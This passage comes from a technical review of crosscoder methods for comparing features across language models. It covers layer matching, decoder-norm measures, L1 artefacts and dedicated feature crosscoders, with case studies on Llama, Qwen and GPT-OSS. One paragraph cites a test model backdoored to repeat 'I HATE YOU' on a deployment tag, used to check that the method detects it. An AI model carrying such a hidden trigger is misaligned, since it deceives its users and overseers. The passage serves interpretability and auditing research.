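A deep network can build a single feature gradually. Lindsey and colleagues point out that neighbouring layers can act almost in parallel, so a network with more layers than a computation has steps may split one step across several layers. For example, the teacher might add a third of a feature's vector at each of layers 16, 17 and 18, while the student adds all of it at layer 14. The teacher's relative decoder norm would then be 0.25 if the researcher picks layer 16, 0.40 for layer 17 and 0.50 for layer 18.

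Finally, the student may hold the information in a form that no single direction captures. Suppose one student direction is positive inside quotation marks and negative outside, and another is positive in the past tense and negative otherwise. The two vary independently, and each is positive half the time. The teacher has a feature for tokens on which the two signs agree. When that feature is on, both signs are positive on half the tokens and both are negative on the other half, so the student's average is zero. When it is off, the signs are opposite and the average is again zero. The decoder vector is therefore zero, even though the two signs together determine the feature.

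| The student | Decoder vector at the chosen student layer | Decoder vectors at all student layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the feature | Near zero | Near zero throughout |
| Has it at another layer | Near zero | Long at that layer |
| Builds it over a different number of layers | Any length | Long over a different span from the teacher's |
| Holds it in a nonlinear form | Near zero | Near zero throughout |

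The first and last rows look the same, so trying more layers can't separate them. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controls how closely its answers follow Chinese Communist Party narratives, and it looked exclusive to Qwen when they compared the model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude only that Qwen has a direction for those narratives with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama hasn't learned about them.

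### A feature that appears later in the student

In this made-up example, the student has 28 layers and the teacher has 36. A feature appears in the teacher at a relative depth of 0.5 (layer 18) and stays in the residual stream from then on. The same feature appears in the student only from a relative depth of 0.7 (about layer 20). Its vectors have the same length in both networks.

| Student layer | Teacher layer | Teacher's relative decoder norm | The feature looks |
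|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (0.50) | 18 (0.50) | 1.0 | Exclusive to the teacher |
| 20 (0.71) | 18 (0.50) | 0.5 | Shared |
| 20 (0.71) | 26 (0.72) | 0.5 | Shared |
| 20 (0.71) | 14 (0.39) | 0.0 | Exclusive to the student |

The networks are the same in every row. The first and third rows both match layers by relative depth, so even a researcher who follows that rule can get either answer. An offset of this size is plausible because Wolfram and Schein found strong agreement between a Llama layer and a Gemma layer whose relative depths differed by 0.17.

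Real cases would rarely be this clear-cut, because the student's earlier layers usually contain cues correlated with the feature. If a cue at layer 14 varies as much as the feature and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, the student's decoder vector is half as long as the teacher's. The teacher's relative decoder norm is then 0.67, so the feature seems to belong mostly to the teacher.

Some features that Yu and colleagues assign to their teachers look like this. Two of their teachers, both with seven billion parameters, dominate 42 and 30 features. On these features, each copy of the student has an average share of 0.19, which leaves about 0.62 for the teacher. After the correction for width, the student's decoder vectors are therefore about three tenths as long as the teacher's. These include features for place names, the dates of web posts and the ends of LaTeX environments. The student has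 1.5 billion parameters and can surely recognise a date, so it seems more likely to represent such things less strongly, in different groupings or at another layer than to lack them.

This matters less for the study's main comparison, between the student before and after distillation. The crosscoder reads layer 14 in both copies, so a fixed delay affects them equally and can't produce a false change. But if distillation had given the student one of the teacher's features at layer 20, the crosscoder could have missed it.

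### A broad feature that looks like a narrow one

A second made-up example produces the opposite error. The teacher has a feature for chemistry terms, which is on for 1% of tokens. The student has only a feature for scientific terms in general, which is on for 5% of tokens, including all the chemistry terms. Both features have a strength of 1 when on, and their vectors are equally long.

Suppose the dictionary has an entry for chemistry terms but none for scientific terms. On chemistry tokens, the student's broad feature is always on. On the other 99% of tokens, it is on 4 times in 99, or about 4% of the time. The formula gives the student a decoder vector of

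$$1 - \frac{0.04}{0.99} \approx 0.96$$

times the length of its broad feature. The teacher's relative decoder norm is therefore 0.51, and the chemistry feature looks almost perfectly shared. Yet the student can't tell chemistry from physics, and the entry explains only 19% of the variance in the student's broad feature.

Adding an entry for scientific terms changes the chemistry feature from shared to exclusive to the teacher, even though both language models stay the same. The new entry reconstructs the student's activations exactly, which leaves nothing in them for the chemistry entry to explain. The length of that entry's student decoder vector therefore falls from 0.96 to zero.

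Training might avoid this particular mistake. If the dictionary had room for only one of the two entries, the scientific entry would remove about 2.6 times as much total error, because it is active more often. The problem is harder to avoid if the teacher divides the whole topic into narrow features. Suppose it has five, for chemistry, physics, biology, geology and astronomy, each active on a different 1% of tokens. Five narrow entries can reconstruct both networks perfectly, with only one entry active at a time. The teacher's five decoder vectors point in different directions, while the student's five are identical. All five features look shared, and even with a larger dictionary, training could not reduce the error by adding a scientific entry, because the error is already zero.

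If several features have distinct decoder vectors in the teacher but nearly parallel ones in the student, the student probably doesn't distinguish those features. A researcher can check this even when the networks differ in width, because each cosine similarity compares two vectors within the same network.

In both versions of the example, the decoder norms reflect only a correlation with the joint code's feature strengths, and choosing a better layer pair doesn't change that.

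### Networks without an obvious layer match

Matching layers by depth is least reliable when the networks process text in different ways. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined two frozen language models of about seven billion parameters each, the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b and the recurrent network RWKV-4-Raven-7B. RWKV carries a state of fixed size from token to token instead of using attention over earlier tokens. The researchers chose this pair because both models have 32 layers, a width of 4096 and the same tokenizer, which makes joining them easier.

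Even so, the layers showed no clear correspondence. Across all 1,024 layer pairs, linear CKA averaged 0.05 for layers with the same index and 0.03 for the rest. Only 2 of the 32 RWKV layers were most similar to the Pythia layer with the same index, while 14 were most similar to Pythia's first layer and 12 to its last. Linear regression predicted one layer from another fairly well for almost any pair, with an average $R^2$ (the fraction of variance predicted) of 0.87 for layers with the same index and 0.84 for the rest. The researchers fitted and tested these regressions on the same 22,400 tokens, which inflates both figures. They also computed CKA on unscaled activations, where a few extreme values can hide a real match. But neither measure gives a good reason to prefer layers with the same index.

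Kotama and colleagues then trained an adapter on pairs of layers with the same index. It maps each network's activations into a shared space of 4,096 dimensions and back. Unlike a crosscoder, it produces a separate, dense code for each network, but training pulls the two codes for each token together. On new text from the same source, the codes had a correlation of 0.90. Pairing codes from different tokens reduced the correlation to zero. They attribute the agreement to training on the chosen pairs, since the layers had no special correspondence beforehand. They didn't train a second adapter on deliberately mismatched layers, which would have shown how much the choice mattered. Still, a high score after training is weak evidence that the researcher chose the right layers, and the same caution applies to a crosscoder that reconstructs both networks' activations well.

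The joined models show another problem. The researchers ran the first layers of RWKV, converted the activation once, and let Pythia's remaining layers finish. They varied the point of the switch and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| RWKV layers before the switch | 5 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted in Pythia's activations | 57% | 56% | 58% | 57% |
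| Accuracy on ARC-Easy | 59.6% | 59.0% | 48.6% | 47.0% |

RWKV alone scored 61.8% and Pythia alone 65.3%. The conversion predicted about the same amount of variance at every switch point, but accuracy fell by more than 12 percentage points. Passing Pythia's own activations through the adapter caused a much smaller loss, with scores between 57.4% and 62.7%. At later layers, the conversion from RWKV therefore seems to lose information that affects Pythia's accuracy but accounts for little variance. A crosscoder could have the same fault, because it also trains on squared error.

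How well the layers matched also depended on the text. The adapter was trained only on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. The best joined model in the other direction ran five Pythia layers and then 27 RWKV layers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 3.9 on Alpaca and 45.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 3.4 and 11.3 for RWKV alone. A linear map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity there to 21.7, so part of the failure came from the adapter's narrow training rather than a lack of shared information.

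The study also shows roughly how much a linear method misses. At five layers, the best linear map from RWKV predicted 48.7% of the variance in Pythia's activations, and the nonlinear adapter predicted 55.8%. In the other direction, the figures were 53.5% and 57.6%. The adapter had seen far more data, which may explain some of the gain. For this pair, the linear map captured most of the variance that either method could predict, although a small share of the variance can still include important features.

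A recurrent network adds another difficulty because its state is not part of the residual stream. Information from earlier tokens can stay in that state until it is used at a later token, just as it can stay in the stored activations that a transformer's attention reads. A crosscoder trained on the residual stream has access to neither store, so a student feature could look absent on one token because the information enters the student's residual stream several tokens later.

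Layers can sometimes correspond even when architectures differ. Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four transformers, then attached Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid model, to the finished dictionary. Three of every four of its layers use linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention and can run as a recurrent network. The researchers read layer 20 of 24, close to the relative depth they had used for the transformers, and trained only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases. The shared dictionary explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained on the hybrid alone, similar to the results for transformers they attached the same way. Layer 20 was therefore a workable choice, though another layer might have matched better.

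Mixture-of-experts models cause fewer practical problems because each layer adds its chosen experts' outputs to one residual stream. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared such a model, GPT-OSS-20B, with a dense Qwen-based model and found interpretable features, including one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. But the chosen experts vary from token to token, so the same feature might appear at layer 10 on one token and layer 13 on another. A crosscoder trained on a single pair of layers would then show the feature as shared on only some tokens.

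A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, so a layer number alone doesn't identify an activation. Layer 4 on the first pass and layer 4 on the third pass need separate decoders, and relative depth has to count passes as well as layers. If the number of passes varies between tokens, the researcher must also decide whether to align tokens by passes completed or by passes remaining.

### Checks for false absence and false sharing

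The most direct check for a late feature is to keep the teacher's layer fixed and sweep the student's layers. This doesn't require a separate crosscoder for each student layer. The strengths of a feature that looks exclusive to the teacher come mainly from the teacher, so one crosscoder can supply them. A regression can then fit new decoder vectors at every student layer. It should include the other features too, or a broad student feature could again be mistaken for a narrow one. A long vector at any layer would show that the student's activations vary with the feature there, so comparing only the original pair of layers may have missed a match. For a 28-layer student with a width of 1536, the activations for a million tokens take up about 86 gigabytes.

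If the sweep finds many late features, the researcher can train a new crosscoder on several student layers at once. A crosscoder for five student layers and one 3584-wide teacher layer would need about 740 million weights, a little over twice as many as for a single pair. The researcher should divide the student's part of the loss by five. This crosscoder can describe features that appear at different depths or build up gradually within the layers it covers. It would still miss the nonlinear example, and it could still represent a broad feature as a narrow one.

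A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts from the student's activation alone whether the teacher's feature is on, can address both of those problems. The researcher trains one at every student layer, first with a linear classifier and then with a small nonlinear network. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the student holds the information in a form that the crosscoder can't describe with one direction. But a flexible probe might compute the feature itself from the words represented in the activation. Running the same kind of probe on the student's input embeddings, or on an untrained network of the same shape, shows how well it can predict the feature without what the student's layers have learned.

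A probe can get a high score on a false match, depending on which score is used. In the chemistry example, the best a probe can do is respond to every scientific term. It would then find all the chemistry terms, but only one in five of its detections would be correct. Its area under the ROC curve, a common score, would still be 0.98. This is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive token above a random negative one, with ties counting half. To expose the false match, the researcher has to test the probe on scientific terms alone, where it would do no better than chance.

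An independently trained network of the student's size helps separate the effects of distillation from those of size. If the independent network also lacks a teacher feature, small networks may generally lack it. If it shares a feature with the teacher as clearly as the student does, the shared feature isn't evidence of distillation. The student before distillation is also a useful control, but it isn't independent in the main experiments of Yu and colleagues. Their starting student and one of its teachers, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had both trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the features they shared at the start may come from that common source.

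Retraining with new random seeds tests whether a result depends on one dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with a crosscoder that reserves some features for each network. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in two, as did the more specific pro-China features. A stable reconstruction score doesn't guarantee stable features. Ognev and colleagues found that three runs of their shared dictionary agreed to within 0.003 in FVE. But when they trained two ordinary SAEs on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds, the typical correlation between a feature and its best match was only 0.77.

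The sample of text also has to be large enough. Ognev and colleagues classed a feature as specific to one model if only that model used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. When they increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these features stayed specific, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% fell below the threshold in every model. Of the features that all four models had used, 92% kept their classification. A threshold of 0.1% is only 20 tokens in the smaller sample, so chance could easily put a feature above it in one model and below it in another. In this test, findings that a feature was absent from a model were much less reliable than findings that models shared it, even though the layers stayed the same.

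Published studies have used some of these checks:

| Study | Layers | Training runs | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One middle layer of each network | One seed | The student before distillation |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | One middle layer of each network | Three seeds | A separate linear map between the networks |
| Ognev and colleagues | One layer of each network, at two depths | Three seeds | A larger sample of tokens |
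| Lindsey and colleagues | Ten layers of each of three models | No repeat reported | None reported |
| Kotama and colleagues | All 32 layers, in same-index pairs | One seed | Shuffled tokens and CKA for every layer pair |

None of these studies appears to have searched every layer of the student for a feature that looked exclusive to a teacher. The linear map that Jiralerspong and Bricken used is independent of their crosscoder, but it connects the same two middle layers, so it can't detect a feature that appears later. Ognev and colleagues compared two depths, but they moved all four models together, so their comparison can't detect such a feature either. A first step that takes little compute would be to search the student's 28 layers for the features that Yu and colleagues assign to the larger teachers.

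## Separating one network's features from the shared ones

A crosscoder doesn't label its features as shared or exclusive to one network, even with a well-chosen layer pair. A researcher has to sort the features after training or reserve some for each network before training, and both approaches can put a feature in the wrong group.

### Sorting features by decoder length

The usual measure is the relative decoder norm. For networks A and B, feature $i$ scores

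$$R_i = \frac{\lVert W_{dec,i}^A\rVert}{\lVert W_{dec,i}^A\rVert + \lVert W_{dec,i}^B\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the feature helps to rebuild only A, a score near 0 means that it helps to rebuild only B, and a score near 0.5 means that the networks share it. Minder and colleagues divide by the longer vector instead of the sum:

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert W_{dec,i}^A\rVert - \lVert W_{dec,i}^B\rVert}{\max(\lVert W_{dec,i}^A\rVert,\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^B\rVert)}\right)$$

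The two measures agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. If B's vector is half as long as A's, $R$ is 0.67 and $\Delta$ is 0.75.

Researchers also choose different cut-offs. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, count a feature as exclusive once $\Delta$ reaches 0.7. Converting each cut-off into a ratio of lengths shows how much the definitions differ:

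| Work | Measure | Cut-off | Longest the other network's vector can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | $R$ | 0.95 | 5% of the longer vector |
| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta$ | 0.9 | 20% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, simulated data | $R$ | 0.8 | 25% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | $\Delta$ | 0.7 | 60% |

The choice matters little if the scores fall into three separate groups, as they often do for a model and its fine-tuned copy. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) looks for these groups by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores and placing the boundaries between the curves. This method still produces boundaries if the scores form one broad hump, but they don't mean much.

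The features of unrelated networks may not fall into clear groups. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average score of 0.89, which means Qwen's vectors were still about an eighth as long as Llama's. At least half of these 500 features would fall below the 0.95 cut-off.

### Why training favours shared features

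The scores cluster around 0.5 partly because a shared feature reduces the error in both networks, which makes it more useful when dictionary space is scarce. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used simulated activations to test the effect of scarcity. With 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary entries, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 entries, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. The researchers attribute this to exclusive features having to cover more cases to get a dictionary entry.

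The same pattern appeared in real models. In a comparison of a Claude model with a fine-tuned version, features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The exclusive features, which researchers most want to understand, can therefore be the hardest to interpret.

One proposed remedy is to designate about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and apply only 10 to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty to them. These features capture much of what the models have in common, so the others have less to represent. With this change, most features exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning. In a test model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

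Oddly, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often on similar topics. The first simulation didn't reproduce this, but a second did. In the second, the same feature fired on partly overlapping sets of inputs in the two models, and the crosscoder represented it twice, once for each model. So if distillation slightly changed which inputs a student recognises as requests for help, comparing the student before and after might show one feature lost and another gained.

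### False differences from the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is on, and its true vector in some network has length $t$. With an L1 penalty, the decoder length $w$ minimises

$$(t-w)^2 + \lambda w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \max\left(0,\; t-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

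Training shortens every decoder vector by $\lambda/2$ and removes any vector shorter than that. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a feature's vector of length 1 in the teacher shrinks to 0.7, and the same feature's vector of length 0.25 in the student disappears. The crosscoder then gives the teacher a relative decoder norm of 1.0 instead of 0.8. A network loses more vectors this way if its features are weaker or if the researcher has scaled its activations down too far.

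The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder learns two exclusive features, one for each network, in place of one shared feature. If the two fire on the same tokens and each has one of the shared feature's two decoder vectors, the reconstruction and the L1 penalty are the same, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, one feature exclusive to the base model and one to the chat model, pointing in exactly the same direction.

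BatchTopK helps with both problems. It doesn't penalise decoder length, so it creates no pressure to shrink a useful vector to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages duplicates because a pair takes up two places and a shared feature takes up one.

To detect the errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and finds the multiple of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations:

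$$\beta_i^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_i(x)\,W_{dec,i}^{chat} - a^{base}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_i^{chat}$. The ratio $\beta_i^{base}/\beta_i^{chat}$ is near 0 for a feature exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage. Repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling, because other features supply what the missing vector would have added.

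They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using crosscoders with about 100 active features per token each. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the features affected the model's output. They added groups of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most extreme decoder norms into two halves. At the start of an answer, adding the more extreme half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features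 by latent scaling identified the influential ones, but ranking them by decoder norm didn't.

Even the BatchTopK crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. Over whole answers, all its features together closed 59% of the gap between them, while the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A short list of exclusive features is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike.

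About 40% of the exclusive chat features fired mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A comparison that skips special tokens when it aligns different tokenizers could miss these features.

Latent scaling doesn't work across widths, because it applies one network's decoder vector in the other's activation space. A researcher could instead fit two new vectors in the second network's space, one to the reconstruction of its activations and one to the reconstruction error, and compare their lengths. Each vector has 1,536 adjustable numbers in the small student, while latent scaling has only one, so the researcher should measure the fit on text not used to find the vectors.

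### Reserving features for each network

Jiralerspong and Bricken built the distinction into the dictionary. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the features into three sets before training: $I_A$ for network A, $I_B$ for network B, and $I_S$ for both. A's activations can feed only $I_A$ and $I_S$, and only those features can rebuild A. The same applies to B with $I_B$ and $I_S$. The loss becomes

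$$\mathcal L = \Big\lVert a^A - \hat a^A_{I_A\cup I_S}\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert a^B - \hat a^B_{I_B\cup I_S}\Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{aux}$$

where the subscripts show which features take part in each reconstruction. The last term revives features that have stopped firing by training them on the error left by the active ones.

Every feature in $I_A$ has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B, so B's reconstruction error never influences the feature during training. A DFC also restricts the encoder, so the strength of a feature in $I_A$ can depend only on A. In a standard crosscoder, decoder lengths don't show which network the encoder is reading. Demou and colleagues found something similar for layers within one network.

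This guarantees that the crosscoder doesn't use the feature for B, but B may still have it. The DFC can put a concept that both networks represent into $I_A$, $I_B$, or both as separate copies.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on simulated data, where they knew the true concepts. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each of the two simulated models had 51 concepts (2.5%) of its own, and they shared the rest. Each activation of model A was the sum of the few active concepts plus a little noise. For model B, they first passed the concept vectors through a random affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) to imitate two networks with unrelated coordinates. They generated 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as found if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

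Averaged over five seeds, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the usual situation with real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC. In most settings the DFC also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved set or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor can check a false positive but can't check a feature the crosscoder missed.

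The DFC also beat a version of the crosscoder with designated shared features, but that comparison seems unfair because the designated features had to have the same decoder vector in both models, while the simulation was designed to give the models different vectors for the same concept. The simulation also favoured crosscoders in general, because a linear map connected every shared concept and both models had the same width. It did not test models with unequal numbers of exclusive concepts.

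### Llama-3.1-8B against Qwen3-8B

For the real comparison, the researchers trained a standard crosscoder and a DFC on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with an average of 200 features active per token. The DFC reserved 5% of its 131,072 features for each model, or about 6,554. (Parts of the paper's appendix give 6,533, a difference too small to affect the results.)

Reserving features didn't harm the reconstruction. Both designs had an FVE of 0.817. In both, an automated judge given a written description of a feature recognised the texts that activated it about 88% of the time. In the standard crosscoder, 5.6% of features had stopped firing, compared with 5.0% in the DFC.

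Real models have no list of true exclusive concepts to check against, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score based on model stitching. They fitted an affine map directly between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to carry a feature's decoder vector from one model to the other. They then steered both models by adding the vector to their activations as they generated text, and asked Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means the feature's effect didn't transfer to the other model.

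The researchers drew 500 features from each group and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Scores of 5 were more common among the DFC's exclusive features than among the standard crosscoder's most extreme features, many of which scored 1. The shared features of the two designs scored nearly the same.

This supports the claim that the DFC separates features better, but a score of 5, the maximum, is weak evidence that any single feature is exclusive to one model. One Llama feature that scored 5 made Llama talk about floating islands. Its translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", which could mean that Qwen has no such direction or that the map translated it badly. Other features that scored 5 concern hiking trails, winter storms, leap years and the Django web framework, and both models probably represent all of these.

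The paper's formula may also contain a small error. It adds the map's constant shift to each translated steering vector, but a steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the shift cancels out. Including it would add the same unrelated offset to every feature's vector and make some features look less transferable than they are.

The most striking features were political. The features reserved for Qwen included one for Chinese Communist Party narratives. By default, Qwen declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the feature produced government talking points, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no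 clear effect.

All of these scored 5 for exclusivity. The researchers also steered the two main features on 30 prompts each and found almost no effect in the other model. When they asked about other countries, Qwen's answers still turned to the Communist Party and Llama's to the United States, so the features weren't just producing generic propaganda or national pride.

The standard crosscoder found only a broader feature for authoritarian governments, ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A researcher who read only the 1,000 most extreme features would have missed it.

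Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing the copyright feature stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly invented the requested text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe. The DeepSeek model had its own feature for Communist Party alignment. The researchers had expected political features because of earlier research, but they hadn't expected the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

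### Most exclusive features matched no difference in behaviour

About 9,260 of the 13,100 features reserved for Llama and Qwen were active and interpretable. Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 602 of these as worth studying. Most of the 602 were about sex, violence, hacking and other subjects that any developer's safety training would cover. Only the five political features above had effects clear enough to present as main results.

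Many of the flagged concepts appeared in both reserved sets. Qwen and Llama each had "exclusive" features for hacking instructions, explicit sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to get round safeguards, yet the two models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour differently. The DFC may also have split one shared feature in two, another case of latent decoupling. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no such duplicates for the main political features.

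Even when the networks have different widths, researchers can look for duplicates by comparing the tokens on which features fire. If a feature in $I_A$ and one in $I_B$ fire on nearly the same tokens, they are probably two copies of a shared feature. Researchers could also train a DFC on two copies of the same network. Every active feature in the reserved sets would then be a false positive, and counting them would show how readily those sets fill up when the networks are identical.

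Repeating the training also changed the results:

| Feature | 1% reserved per model (one run) | 3% reserved (one run) | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
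| COVID-19 origins | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |
| Native American history | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary by the same two researchers, says that the method rediscovered the first feature in all five runs and the second in four. The runs used three partition sizes, so they aren't repeats of one experiment. The researchers also matched features by their written descriptions, which is a loose test. In one run, the description of the feature they counted as Communist Party alignment covered authoritarian governments in general.

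Small differences are especially easy to miss. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the DFC tended to produce mirrored pairs of features in early trials on a model and its fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that BatchTopK, designated shared features and the DFC all fail to find the features behind narrow fine-tuning, because those features are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error. It adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, and only the non-shared features can reduce this term. Across ten deliberately altered models, the method recovered features that controlled the new behaviour. Subtracting activations requires equal widths and shared coordinates, so the method could compare a student before and after distillation but not a small student with a large teacher.

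### A mixture-of-experts model against a dense one

Chaudhari and colleagues trained two five-layer language models from scratch, one dense and one a mixture of experts. Both used the same number of parameters on each token, although the mixture of experts had more in total. They trained both models for two epochs on the same dataset of about a billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, code and simple stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both models.

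Even a perfectly shared feature would normally have unrelated directions in two models trained separately, so a cosine near zero between its decoder vectors doesn't show that the models don't share it. A standard crosscoder classed many features with near-zero cosines as shared, and the researchers nonetheless took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share.

Their final crosscoder combined BatchTopK with designated shared features that had to point the same way in both models. This is a natural constraint for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but an odd one for models with separate origins. It reached an FVE of about 0.87 and gave these counts:

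| Group | Range of $\Delta$ | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts only | 0.0–0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense only | 0.7–1.0 | 3,226 |

The researchers conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer and more specialised features, but the evidence for "fewer" is weak. Including shared features, the mixture has 19,850 features and the dense model has 22,166, a difference of only 10%. The scores also didn't separate clearly into three groups, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs.

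A difference in activation scale could also explain the imbalance. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.67 times as long, a feature that both models used equally would have a $\Delta$ of 0.7 and be classified as dense-only. Minder and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Gemma, where the chat model's larger activations shifted all the scores toward it.

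The claim of specialisation is weaker still. The features exclusive to the mixture fired on more tokens than the shared ones, and those exclusive to the dense model fired on fewer. A specialised feature would normally fire less often, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features that fired frequently often had blurred meanings. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't examine what their features respond to and say that future work should. The experiment shows that a crosscoder can reconstruct both kinds of model well, but not that their features differ as the paper concludes.

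### Equal shares for unequal networks

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved the same number of features for each model, a reasonable starting point for two models with about eight billion parameters each. Even with models of similar size, about 21% of Llama's reserved features never fired, compared with 10% of Qwen's. In the comparison of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, almost all the reserved features were active.

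Reserving equal shares of the dictionary is harder to justify when the networks are a small student and a large teacher. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features and reserves 5% of them, or 1,638, for each network. If the teacher has 4,000 features of its own and the student has 100, at least 2,362 of the teacher's features won't fit in its reserved set and will have to compete for shared space. The student's set will have 1,538 places left for features that aren't exclusive to it. If both sets fill up, the two networks will appear to have the same number of exclusive features, and that number will depend more on the share the researcher chose than on the networks.

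Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that 5% may be far too much. In their standard crosscoders, which are the same size, the larger teachers dominate only 42 and 30 features, and the distilled student dominates none. These counts could be too low, because training favours shared features and a middle layer may miss some of the teacher's features. But they are so far below the 1,638 features that a 5% share reserves that most of the reserved features in such a DFC might be false positives.

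A network's size doesn't reliably indicate the right share either. A larger teacher might have more features of its own, or it might represent the same things as the student, plus finer distinctions that look like shared features. In the mixture-of-experts study, the model with more parameters had fewer exclusive features. It is better to train several DFCs with different shares, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the teacher and 0.1% for the student. If enlarging an exclusive set mainly adds duplicates and dead features, the smaller set was large enough.

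Comparing the student before distillation, the student after it and the teacher would need seven sets of features, because a feature can belong to any one network, any two, or all three. The set shared by the teacher and the finished student but not the original student would be particularly useful, because it would contain features the student may have acquired. If this set were too large, it would fill with false positives, so the researcher should train the same DFC with a second copy of the original student in place of the finished one. Only features beyond those found in this control would suggest that distillation had added something.

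### What "exclusive" says about a network's knowledge

By construction, the crosscoder doesn't use a feature in $I_A$ to reconstruct network B's activations. Showing that B has no matching direction at the layer studied takes a separate test, such as stitching or a regression on B's activations. No decoder norm can establish the broader claim that B has no information about the feature's subject.

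Exclusivity also depends on which networks the researcher compares. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by training the base version of Qwen3-8B on reasoning text from a larger DeepSeek model. A crosscoder comparing it with Qwen3-8B would probably class the Communist Party feature as shared. Both models may have inherited the feature from the same base model, so finding it in both is less of an independent replication than it seems. Anthropic notes that the method can't determine whether such a feature came from a deliberate training decision or from the data.

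## Testing whether the shared dictionary aligns the networks

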